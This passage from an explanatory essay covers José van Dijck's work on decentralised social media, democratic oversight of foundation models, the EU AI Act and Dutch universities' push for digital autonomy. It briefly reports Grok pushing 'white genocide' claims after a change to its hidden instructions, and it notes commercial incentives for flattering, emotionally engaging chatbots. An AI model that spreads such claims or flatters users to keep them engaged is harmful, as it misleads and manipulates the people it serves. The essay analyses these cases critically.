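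Mastodon uses ActivityPub, a protocol, or set of rules, that lets different servers work together, as email's protocols do. Mastodon users can therefore follow people on other services that use ActivityPub, such as the video platform PeerTube. Together these services form the "Fediverse". Each server handles its own logins, and nobody can bar a repeat offender from the whole network.

Another protocol, Matrix, also connects independent servers but allows a single login. PubHubs, a Dutch network designed by the computer scientist Bart Jacobs and his colleagues, uses Matrix. Organisations run their own communities, called hubs, and members log in with an electronic identity that can disclose one fact about them, such as their age group, and keep the rest private. Van Dijck and Jacobs had studied such identity services together in 2020. PubHubs shows that a central login need not give an operator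 a complete profile of each user. However, Sanders and van Dijck note that people are used to passwords, and an unfamiliar login may keep some of them out.

Mastodon's users can move from one server to another and take their contacts with them. Because the data are spread over many servers, it is also harder to build profiles or bring down the whole network in one attack. But Sanders and van Dijck cite measurements from 2019 showing that three cloud providers hosted about two thirds of Mastodon's users, with 30% on Amazon. The measurements predate the departures from Twitter, but they show Mastodon depending on one of the Big Five, much as Gab had depended on Microsoft.

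In 2019, Gab set up its own Mastodon server, which tested how the model handled moderation. Mastodon's developers could not remove Gab because the network had no centre, and the network's communities had no shared rules to act on. Supporters later proposed a covenant, a set of principles that servers would agree to follow. Decentralised moderation is also less democratic than it sounds, because the person who starts a Mastodon server decides its rules and which other servers to block, and the users have no vote. Meta has adopted ActivityPub for its own network, Threads, and Sanders and van Dijck point out that leaving moderation to communities could save the company a great deal of money.

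In the period Sanders and van Dijck describe, a German non-profit company maintained Mastodon's software. Its founder, Eugen Rochko, was the only employee, worked with a few freelancers and refused offers of venture capital. About 8,500 donors contributed some 30,000 euros a month. This income allowed Mastodon to operate without advertising or collecting personal data, but left little to spend on security or a simpler interface, and its unpaid moderators could quit at any time. Sanders and van Dijck suggest subscriptions as a steadier source of money that would also give users more influence.

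Their framework is a guide for discussion. It draws on examples, and it neither ranks the values nor measures how much privacy or safety a given choice produces. It is useful because it makes disagreements specific. People who argue about whether Mastodon is "better" than X may really disagree about logins or moderation. Other researchers also reject the idea that decentralisation is simply the opposite of centralisation. *Decentralised content moderation* defines its subject as a relative spread of decision-making power.

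The chapter gives less attention to changes that nobody chooses. It asks designers and users to deliberate about each feature, but Mastodon's dependence on Amazon arose because many server operators separately rented convenient hosting. *Seeing the Politics of Decentralized Social Media Protocols* (2025) identifies the return of concentrated power as a recurring concern in research on these networks. Good initial design will not prevent it. In *Decentralized Social Media Platforms*, the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung calls on legislators to make interoperability mandatory. The Digital Markets Act requires this of the largest messaging services but not of social networks, so someone who leaves Facebook for Mastodon still loses contact with friends who stay.

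### Three conditions for overseeing AI

In 2023 van Dijck extended her work to generative AI in two papers with Fabian Ferrari, who studies the governance of AI, and the language technology researcher Antal van den Bosch. One of them, *Foundation Models and the Privatization of Public Knowledge*, deals with the large models on which companies build chatbots and other applications. Ferrari's chapter in *Governing the Digital Society* gives an example of this privatization. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on 45 terabytes of text, about 300 billion words, from public sources such as Wikipedia and GitHub and from sources it did not disclose. The company also used the transformer, a network design that Google researchers had published in 2017. OpenAI thus relied on open knowledge to make a model that outsiders could not examine.

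"Privatization" is a strong word for this, because Wikipedia is still free to read after a company has copied it. The worry becomes more serious if people start getting their knowledge from the model instead. They can look up a Wikipedia article's sources and correct its mistakes, but they can't inspect or correct the data behind a closed model's answers.

The second paper, *Observe, Inspect, Modify*, recommends three conditions for democratic oversight. Ferrari's chapter restates them and applies them to drafts of the European AI Act. The conditions rest on the idea that regulators can govern a technology only if they have defined it precisely, as aviation authorities do when they approve an aircraft's engines and other parts.

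Observability means knowing what a system consists of and how it relates to the industry around it. ChatGPT, the visible part, runs on a model that needs chips and data centres. Ferrari compares these three layers to the crown, trunk and lower parts of van Dijck's tree. Within the model, he distinguishes the network's architecture, the training data and the training procedure. Public debate has focused on the data because of copyright and privacy, but a regulator who knows only the data cannot explain why the model behaves as it does.

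Inspectability concerns access to those parts. It ranges from models that only the developer can see, to models that outsiders can query, to models that anyone can download. Google, for instance, disclosed which databases it had used to adapt its PaLM model to medicine, including more than 200,000 questions and answers. Stanford University took its open model Alpaca offline because of safety concerns. Ferrari accepts that a closed model with good safeguards may be preferable to an open one, so the practical question is who should see which part, and for what purpose.

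Modifiability is the ability to have a system changed in the public interest. To reduce gender bias, for example, developers can alter the training data before they train a model. After training, changing the data has no effect unless they retrain the model, and editing its numerical weights by hand will probably make it perform worse. They can still adjust it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data. The power to demand changes can be dangerous. China requires labels on AI-generated media and forbids removing them, and Ferrari regards this as a form of censorship. He would tie any such requirement in Europe to democratic values and would not let OpenAI or Google decide how to apply it.

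The timing also matters for the rest of van Dijck's programme, because a school buys a finished chatbot after the developer has made many of the important choices. Public values would have to shape those choices earlier, through the developer or a law that binds it.

Ferrari also wants oversight to address the material properties of AI systems and leave aside what he calls speculative ideas about human extinction. He fears that people who see AI as an existential threat will treat it as a force beyond negotiation. This does not follow, because someone who expects severe harm from a model has all the more reason to want regulators to inspect it and demand changes. The three conditions work equally well for that purpose.

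### What the AI Act now requires

Ferrari finished his chapter in December 2023, when France and Germany still wanted to exempt the makers of foundation models from specific duties. They did not succeed, and the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, has imposed duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models" since August 2025.

The Act provides much of the observability that Ferrari, van Dijck and van den Bosch asked for. Providers must document a model's architecture, size, training process, data sources and energy use, and must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission can request the documentation and evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary, but the public sees only the summary. Free and open-source models are exempt from much of the documentation unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes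 when training used more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of systemic-risk models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

The Act satisfies the third condition indirectly. The Commission can put strong pressure on a provider by requiring it to reduce a risk, restricting its model or having the model withdrawn from the market, but the provider normally works out the technical change.

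In a March 2024 interview for the same volume, the legal scholar Natali Helberger raised a problem that better access would not solve. The Act refers to fundamental rights in general terms and leaves companies and technical standards bodies to work out what these mean for a particular system, a judgement that courts and public institutions used to make. Helberger added that the Act gives citizens hardly any concrete rights, and that large providers benefit most because they can afford to comply. Her objection resembles Papaevangelou and van Drunen's criticism of the European Media Freedom Act.

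### Who carries the burden

Lisanne Hummel, a doctoral researcher in economic public law, argues in her chapter of *Governing the Digital Society* that the Act puts responsibility in the wrong place. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use and set strict duties for high-risk ones, such as systems for education or law enforcement. But if the underlying model is biased, an organisation that builds a school application on it can do little to correct the bias, and may not even find out that the developer has changed the model. Hummel expected large companies to escape most of the burden, leaving it to smaller firms and public institutions.

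She also expected these companies to turn their models into platforms. Apple and Google already set the terms on which developers reach smartphone users. An AI company could do the same through its models, cloud services and developer tools. Even a model that others may use freely can strengthen its owner, because the owner learns which applications built on it are popular and can then produce its own. Hummel compares this to Amazon using sales data from its marketplace to compete with the merchants who sell there.

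The final Act addresses part of her criticism, since it gives model providers duties of their own and requires them to inform the companies that build on their models. It does not deal with market power. The test in the systemic-risk rules is whether a model could cause serious harm, and a company can pass it while controlling the cloud, the model and the most popular application. Hummel suggested adding AI to the services that the Digital Markets Act covers, but warned that this would be slow. That law uses the number of monthly users, which is hard to count for a model that runs inside hundreds of other products.

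Her forecast relies on an analogy with earlier digital markets, and the history of AI supports it only in part. OpenAI, which was not one of the Big Five, started the competition in chatbots, and the French company Mistral also became a serious developer. However, both took money from Microsoft. New companies can enter the market for models, but so far they still depend on the older companies that own the computing power. Hummel and van Dijck worry mainly about control of that computing power.

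### A platform society or an AI society?

Hummel and Ferrari treat AI as a new stage of platform power. In *From the platform society to the AI society*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) argue that some of the theory behind this view no longer fits. They describe an uneven and incomplete transition in which an "AI society" grows out of the platform society and partly breaks with it.

Törnberg and Uitermark's economic argument is that chatbots and social networks keep users for different reasons. People stay on a social network because their friends are on it. A chatbot is useful even to someone who knows no other users, but it becomes harder to leave as it accumulates that person's documents, preferences and habits of work. They call this "cognitive lock-in". It also gives companies a reason to make chatbots flattering or emotionally engaging, much as platforms had a reason to capture attention.

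The political argument concerns van Dijck's mechanism of selection, by which platforms choose which existing posts a user sees. A language model produces the text itself, so whoever trains it influences what that text contains. Törnberg and Uitermark call the struggle over this influence "alignment politics" and say it takes place in the training data, later training, the hidden instructions that a company gives its model, and the rules on permitted content. One of their examples is Grok, the chatbot of Musk's company xAI, which began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa after a change to its instructions, not to the ranking of users' posts.

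Research changes as well. Scholars used to ask platforms for data, and many now rent an AI model to classify texts or even to simulate survey respondents. They depend on a system whose workings they cannot see, and its owner may alter or withdraw it before anyone can repeat the study.

Helmond sees more continuity. In her 2026 article, she traces platformization from the early social web to business models centred on AI, and treats Google's Suncatcher project, a plan for AI computing in space, as another way for a platform company to expand. There is good evidence of continuity in ownership and infrastructure, and Törnberg and Uitermark themselves say that already dominant companies are building AI. Two of van Dijck's mechanisms also apply easily to AI. Conversations with a chatbot become data, and companies sell access to the model or use it to recommend products.

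The difficulty lies in her definition of a platform as a system that organises interactions between users. The definition covers a model that thousands of developers use to reach customers, but not a chatbot giving one person medical advice, because that exchange has no second user. The 2018 theory explains well how the company behind the chatbot became powerful and how it can extend that power to hospitals, but it does little to explain the authority of the chatbot's answer.

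Neither side has measured the change. Törnberg and Uitermark offer a conceptual argument with illustrative cases, and cognitive lock-in is still a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by letting people easily transfer their chat history to a competitor and counting how many switch. The result would matter for policy because interoperability lets people leave a social network without losing touch with their friends there, whereas chatbot users need data portability. Independent researchers would also need access to the systems. The Digital Services Act gives them a right to data from the largest platforms, but Törnberg and Uitermark point out that the AI Act contains no equivalent for language models.

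## Digital autonomy: van Dijck's public and advisory roles

Universities are one of the sectors van Dijck's theory describes, and she has campaigned to change how they use platforms. On 22 December 2019 she and 16 others published an article in the newspaper de Volkskrant. The other signatories included 14 rectors (the academic heads of Dutch universities) and her co-author Thomas Poell.

De Volkskrant's *Digitization threatens our university. It's time to draw a line* (2019) describes everyday academic work. Teachers shared course material through Canvas or Blackboard, Turnitin checked theses for plagiarism in the United States, and Google and Microsoft supplied email and cloud services. The signatories thought universities chose such services for their low prices, which were possible because the companies earned money from user data. They warned that the companies could redesign the systems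 without consulting universities, and that personalised services might crowd out education as a shared good.

The signatories objected to each university dealing with the suppliers on its own, not to commercial services in principle. They proposed a common framework of values, joint conditions for all suppliers, and platforms that would keep user data in public hands. Universities would develop these with the government and SURF, the ICT cooperative owned by Dutch education and research institutions.

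On 7 April 2020, the health minister, Hugo de Jonge, announced that the government was considering two apps against the coronavirus. Van Dijck was one of more than sixty scientists who signed the letter *COVID-19 tracking- en tracingapp en gezondheidsapp* (2020), dated 13 April. According to Utrecht University's *Researchers critical of corona apps*, the signatories asked the government to protect fundamental rights, consult lawyers and social scientists as well as app developers, and keep the apps voluntary.

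On 22 April she spoke to members of parliament, and the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een rondetafelgesprek* (2020) records their questions and her answers. She praised the health ministry for choosing a contact-tracing app in public but said that the ministry had defined the app's purpose too narrowly. She compared such an app to a thermometer in the bag of the public health service, which is of little use if the service lacks the staff, expertise and powers to act on the reading. She said the government should first decide how the app would fit with testing and quarantine and who would supervise it. In her view, people would support the app if they trusted it to be effective and useful, but ease of use alone would not persuade them.

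### Advisory posts, research and opinion

Van Dijck attended that hearing as an invited expert, not as the holder of an advisory post. The closest she has come to such a post is her presidency of the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, which advises the Dutch government on science. ALLEA's *Truth, Trust and Expertise* lists her as the Academy's member of a 2017–2019 working group on public trust in experts. ALLEA is a federation of European academies, not an EU body. Utrecht University's biography of her doesn't mention a seat on a standing advisory body of the Dutch government or the EU.

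Van Dijck led the research on digital media in PERITIA, a project that brought together 11 institutions from nine countries to study when people trust the experts who inform public policy. The EU's Horizon 2020 programme funded the project from 2020 to 2023. She was not a member of its separate advisory board. In a 2020 interview about the project, Science Media Hub's *A scientist's opinion*, she called for systematic checks and balances on digital media to protect trust in institutions.

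She has also helped to oversee media and cultural institutions. She chairs the foundation behind the weekly De Groene Amsterdammer, sits on the supervisory board of the Rijksmuseum, and used to sit on the supervisory board of the broadcaster VPRO. Utrecht University mentions her column in the financial newspaper Het Financieele Dagblad. These positions and the petitions she has signed give her a public voice but no formal part in making government policy.

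### Evidence from schools and universities

Van Dijck's research on schools with Niels Kerssens, a media scholar at Utrecht, is one of two lines of research that support the later campaign. They gave a talk on the platformization of education in January 2020, and another on how the move of Dutch primary education to the cloud affects teachers' autonomy. Their article *Governed by edtech?* (2022) also addresses this autonomy. The campaign cites it to show that specialised education companies, like other sectoral platforms, rely on the largest technology companies. A school that replaces Google's classroom software with a smaller firm's product may therefore still have its data on an American cloud.

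The second line of research measured universities' move to the cloud. *Heads in the Clouds?* (2023), by the computer scientist Tobias Fiebig and colleagues, used internet address records to trace where universities in the United States and several European countries ran their services between 2015 and 2022. Dutch, British and American universities had often outsourced core services, while those in Germany, France, Austria and Switzerland had outsourced them much less. Van Dijck cites the study as showing that almost three quarters of Dutch universities had moved to American cloud companies. Such records can show which company provides a service, but not what its contract allows it to do with the data.

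The study also found that the move began well before the pandemic. This qualifies van Dijck's claim in Computer Weekly's *Dutch universities call for reduced dependence on Big Tech* that the pandemic was the turning point that pushed universities "deep into the Big Tech trap". She does give a good example of the pandemic's effect. In 2019 SURF was developing a video-calling service based on the open-source program Jitsi, but it stopped when universities suddenly had to teach online and chose Microsoft Teams, Google Meet and Zoom. The pandemic seems to have sped up an existing policy and removed one of the alternatives to it.

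### The letters of 2025

By 2025 van Dijck was worried about the American government as well as the companies. The *Open letter to the Executive University Board* (Meijer and van Dijck, 2025) was adapted from a petition by three researchers at Radboud University, including Bart Jacobs, the designer of PubHubs. Utrecht used Microsoft Office 365 for email, documents, video calls and storage, and staff logged in through services that depended on transatlantic connections. Meijer and van Dijck warned that teaching and research would stop at once if the American government cut these connections. The US CLOUD Act could also oblige American companies to hand over data they stored in Europe.

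In the letter, Meijer and van Dijck asked the board to adopt the explicit goal that universities should no longer be consumers of Big Tech services within three years. They accepted that Utrecht could not rebuild its own systems immediately. They wanted it to begin with steps such as running its own mail server and trying Nextcloud, a German open-source program for storing and sharing files. They also wanted it to press for the same goal within SURF and work with universities in Germany and France.

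Nearly 500 staff and students at Utrecht signed. Margot van der Starre replied for the board on 9 July 2025, and according to van Dijck and Meijer the board acknowledged that the situation was serious and agreed to act. Colleagues from all 14 Dutch universities joined them in a national letter, and more than 2,500 university employees supported the call. As Computer Weekly reports, the national letter kept the three-year term and set out seven steps:

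1. List and protect the services that universities still run themselves.
2. Map critical weaknesses and prepare ways to leave suppliers.
3. Create safe storage for research data.
4. Test and strengthen open-source alternatives.
5. Give priority to open-source learning environments in future contracts.
6. Look for European partners.
7. Develop an independent login through SURF.

The third step responds to the American government's removal of climate data. A copy in European storage would help a Dutch university with that problem, but running its own mail server would not, because the lost data belonged to American databases.

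In *Digitale autonomie en het onderwijs in tijden van AI en Big Tech*, van Dijck (2026) illustrates political risk with the International Criminal Court in The Hague. In her account, the court lost access to Microsoft's services because of its case against Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and then decided to switch to an open-source provider. But Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in June 2025 that the company had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. According to Microsoft, only the prosecutor Karim Khan, who was under American sanctions, was disconnected.

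For universities, the case shows that an American sanction can leave the head of investigations at a European-based institution without access to his email. The court considered the risk serious enough to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, a package from a German public organisation. On Microsoft's account, however, the case does not show that an entire institution can lose its systems overnight, which was the fear expressed in the Utrecht letter.

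### What collective autonomy would require

In December 2025, van Dijck and Meijer set out a fuller plan in *Towards a collective digital autonomy for Dutch universities* (2025). They define digital autonomy as the ability to make one's own choices in the digital domain, including control over how systems work, where data are stored, who can see them and at what cost. They use "sovereignty" mainly for states, and "independence" for freedom from outside suppliers. A university can be autonomous even if it keeps its data in a commercial data centre, provided that it controls the conditions and has staff who know the alternatives. This aim is more moderate than that of the letter, which called for universities to stop being consumers of Big Tech services altogether.

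Van Dijck and Meijer call the aim "collective" because no university has enough money or technical staff to achieve it alone. They admit that each university will have to give up some freedom of choice. Delft University of Technology moved its email to Microsoft for security, and its works councils asked what would happen to people's privacy. Van Dijck and Meijer allow universities to weigh values such as security and privacy differently, but also say that shared values must lead to shared choices. Their plan does not settle what happens if Delft still prefers Microsoft after the others have chosen something else.

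The plan explains how universities become tied to a supplier. Companies sell computing power, development tools and finished applications as a package, which is convenient, often cheaper and usually secure. Once a university has paid for the package, a separate tool from SURF is an extra expense. But SURF can maintain its tools only if many universities use them, so each university that leaves makes them harder to sustain for the others. Contracts often last five to fifteen years, and European procurement rules do not let universities exclude suppliers from outside Europe. Even a large European software company such as SAP runs its services on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

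Van Dijck and Meijer propose work at six levels. Universities would first agree on a mission. They would then map their weaknesses, protect the services they still run and pause further outsourcing. Next they would choose priorities together, including the login system, because it gives access to everything else and many universities have left it to Microsoft or Google. A few universities would test each alternative thoroughly before others committed to it, and universities would switch as their contracts ran out. The last two levels extend the cooperation to Dutch schools and to universities elsewhere in Europe.

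One such test began in 2025, with about 70 researchers at five Dutch universities trying out Nextcloud. SURF supports the trial and also assessed the privacy risks. More than fifty German universities already use the program, so it can serve large institutions. The Dutch trial is still small, and its participants belong to a research programme on public values, so they may be more patient with unfamiliar software than most of their colleagues.

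Universities of the Netherlands (UNL), the universities' association, set up a committee on digital autonomy, which started work on a joint strategy in January 2026. That April, Meijer repeated the case for cooperation in Utrecht University's online lecture *Reclaiming digital autonomy at Dutch universities* (2026), and Tim van Neerbos, Utrecht's lead enterprise architect, showed how the university was acting on it.

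### Four kinds of autonomy

Van Dijck extended the argument to the whole education system in the 2026 Kohnstamm Lecture, an annual public lecture in Amsterdam on education. She began with Charlotte, a 14-year-old who had written to a newspaper that ChatGPT stopped children from thinking for themselves and should be banned for under-18s. Van Dijck distinguished four kinds of autonomy and made a suggestion for each.

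| Kind | What it means | What van Dijck suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Pupils learn to find and weigh information and form their own judgement | Teach critical use of AI, and teach pupils to learn without it |
| Professional | Teachers' expertise and judgement guide the learning | Let teachers discuss and try out AI tools, and study what works |
| Institutional | A school controls its main tasks and its curriculum | Avoid dependence on one supplier and agree on joint purchasing |
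| Infrastructural | Institutions decide how their systems work and who can use their data | Build public and academic values into the systems and support alternatives |

The first two kinds are at stake in a case she takes from the magazine De Correspondent. A teacher asked his class to see a performance and report on it. One pupil uploaded a video of the performance to ChatGPT and had the chatbot write the report. The pupil learned little about watching or writing, and the teacher concluded that he was really grading how well pupils could handle AI. Van Dijck accepts that AI tools can help pupils and relieve teachers of laborious tasks. But she says education companies have hardly any evidence for their claims of better teaching and lighter workloads, and asks for more independent research.

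Her example of institutional autonomy comes from vocational education, where employers have always influenced the curriculum. A computing teacher told her that his students were increasingly training to be "Microsoft service engineers". She wants public schools to teach skills that do not depend on a brand.

Van Dijck's central claim is that neither institutional nor individual autonomy can be guaranteed without infrastructural autonomy. Her reason is that suppliers now build AI into the systems schools already run on. Microsoft adds Copilot to its office software and Google adds Gemini to Classroom, so a school may get a chatbot it never chose. In the United States, companies go further and sign contracts with whole campuses, including California State University, which has almost half a million students. The students' use helps improve the products, while the companies still own the infrastructure.

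This reasoning is convincing for institutions, since a school cannot control a tool that it cannot inspect or switch off. It is less convincing for pupils, because a chatbot on a public server could have written the report on the performance just as easily, and Charlotte's complaint would be the same. Conversely, a teacher can have a class write by hand in a school that runs entirely on Microsoft. Van Dijck's suggestions for pupils and teachers need no new infrastructure, so schools could follow them now.

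### The public stack and its first parts

Van Dijck wants a public stack, a full set of digital services based on public values, ranging from cloud storage and search engines to chatbots and teaching applications. Universities would help develop it, ideally with support from other public sectors, the Dutch government and the EU. She says the stack does not exist yet and calls the current projects small steps.

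One of these is UvA AI Chat, which the University of Amsterdam was developing for its students and staff when van Dijck gave the lecture. It resembles ChatGPT, but the university manages it, and students can experiment with it without their data being shared. Another is GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that SURF was building with the research organisation TNO and the Netherlands Forensic Institute, using only lawfully obtained data. The Netherlands had also received approval for an "AI factory" in Groningen, a facility for training large models.

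Each of these projects solves only part of the problem. UvA AI Chat gives the university control of the application, GPT-NL covers the model and its training data, and the Groningen project covers computing power. SURF is working on a connecting layer that would let institutions choose among chatbots instead of accepting the one in their office package.

People also have to want to use the public version. Van Dijck cites a survey at Utrecht in which most students used a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini for their studies. They usually do so through personal accounts, outside the university's systems. If they find a public chatbot less capable, they can keep those accounts, and the university will have paid for an alternative without gaining control over how its students use AI.

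### Cost, convenience and the agreement with the government

In Cursor's *Universities and government join forces on digital autonomy*, a report on a UNL meeting in June 2026, Van Dijck warns that switching software is very expensive and that universities will need far more IT staff to do work that companies such as Microsoft now do for them. She also expects systems to become less easy to use. She still considers the switch necessary because universities are losing control of their data and becoming more dependent on a single company.

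The plan of December 2025 makes similar concessions. Many staff judge software mainly by its convenience, and old and new systems will have to run side by side during the change. Van Dijck and Meijer expect open-source software to save licence fees in the medium term, but they don't estimate the total cost. Without an estimate, a university board can't tell how much teaching or research it would have to give up for greater autonomy. They also report that universities tend to choose the big American companies even from a European catalogue that offers other providers. More alternatives will therefore not be enough unless universities accept some inconvenience.

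Van Dijck and Meijer welcome new European cloud companies such as Stackit but warn that universities could become just as dependent on them. They would make any contract conditional on public values and on a workable way to leave.

At the June meeting, the universities and Willemijn Aerdts, the state secretary for digital economy and sovereignty, signed a letter of intent to work together on the country's digital sovereignty. The year before, Parliament had asked the government to explore how it could help higher education move away from Big Tech, partly so that the government could learn from the attempt. UNL's chair, Caspar van den Berg, said that universities wanted to take the lead. The audience applauded Aerdts for blocking an American company's purchase of Solvinity, the firm behind DigiD, the login that Dutch citizens use for public services.

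Cursor describes the letter as an agreement to cooperate, and Aerdts warned that freeing the country from Big Tech would still take a long time. The three years the campaigners asked for in 2025 end in spring 2028, when some universities may still be bound by their current contracts.
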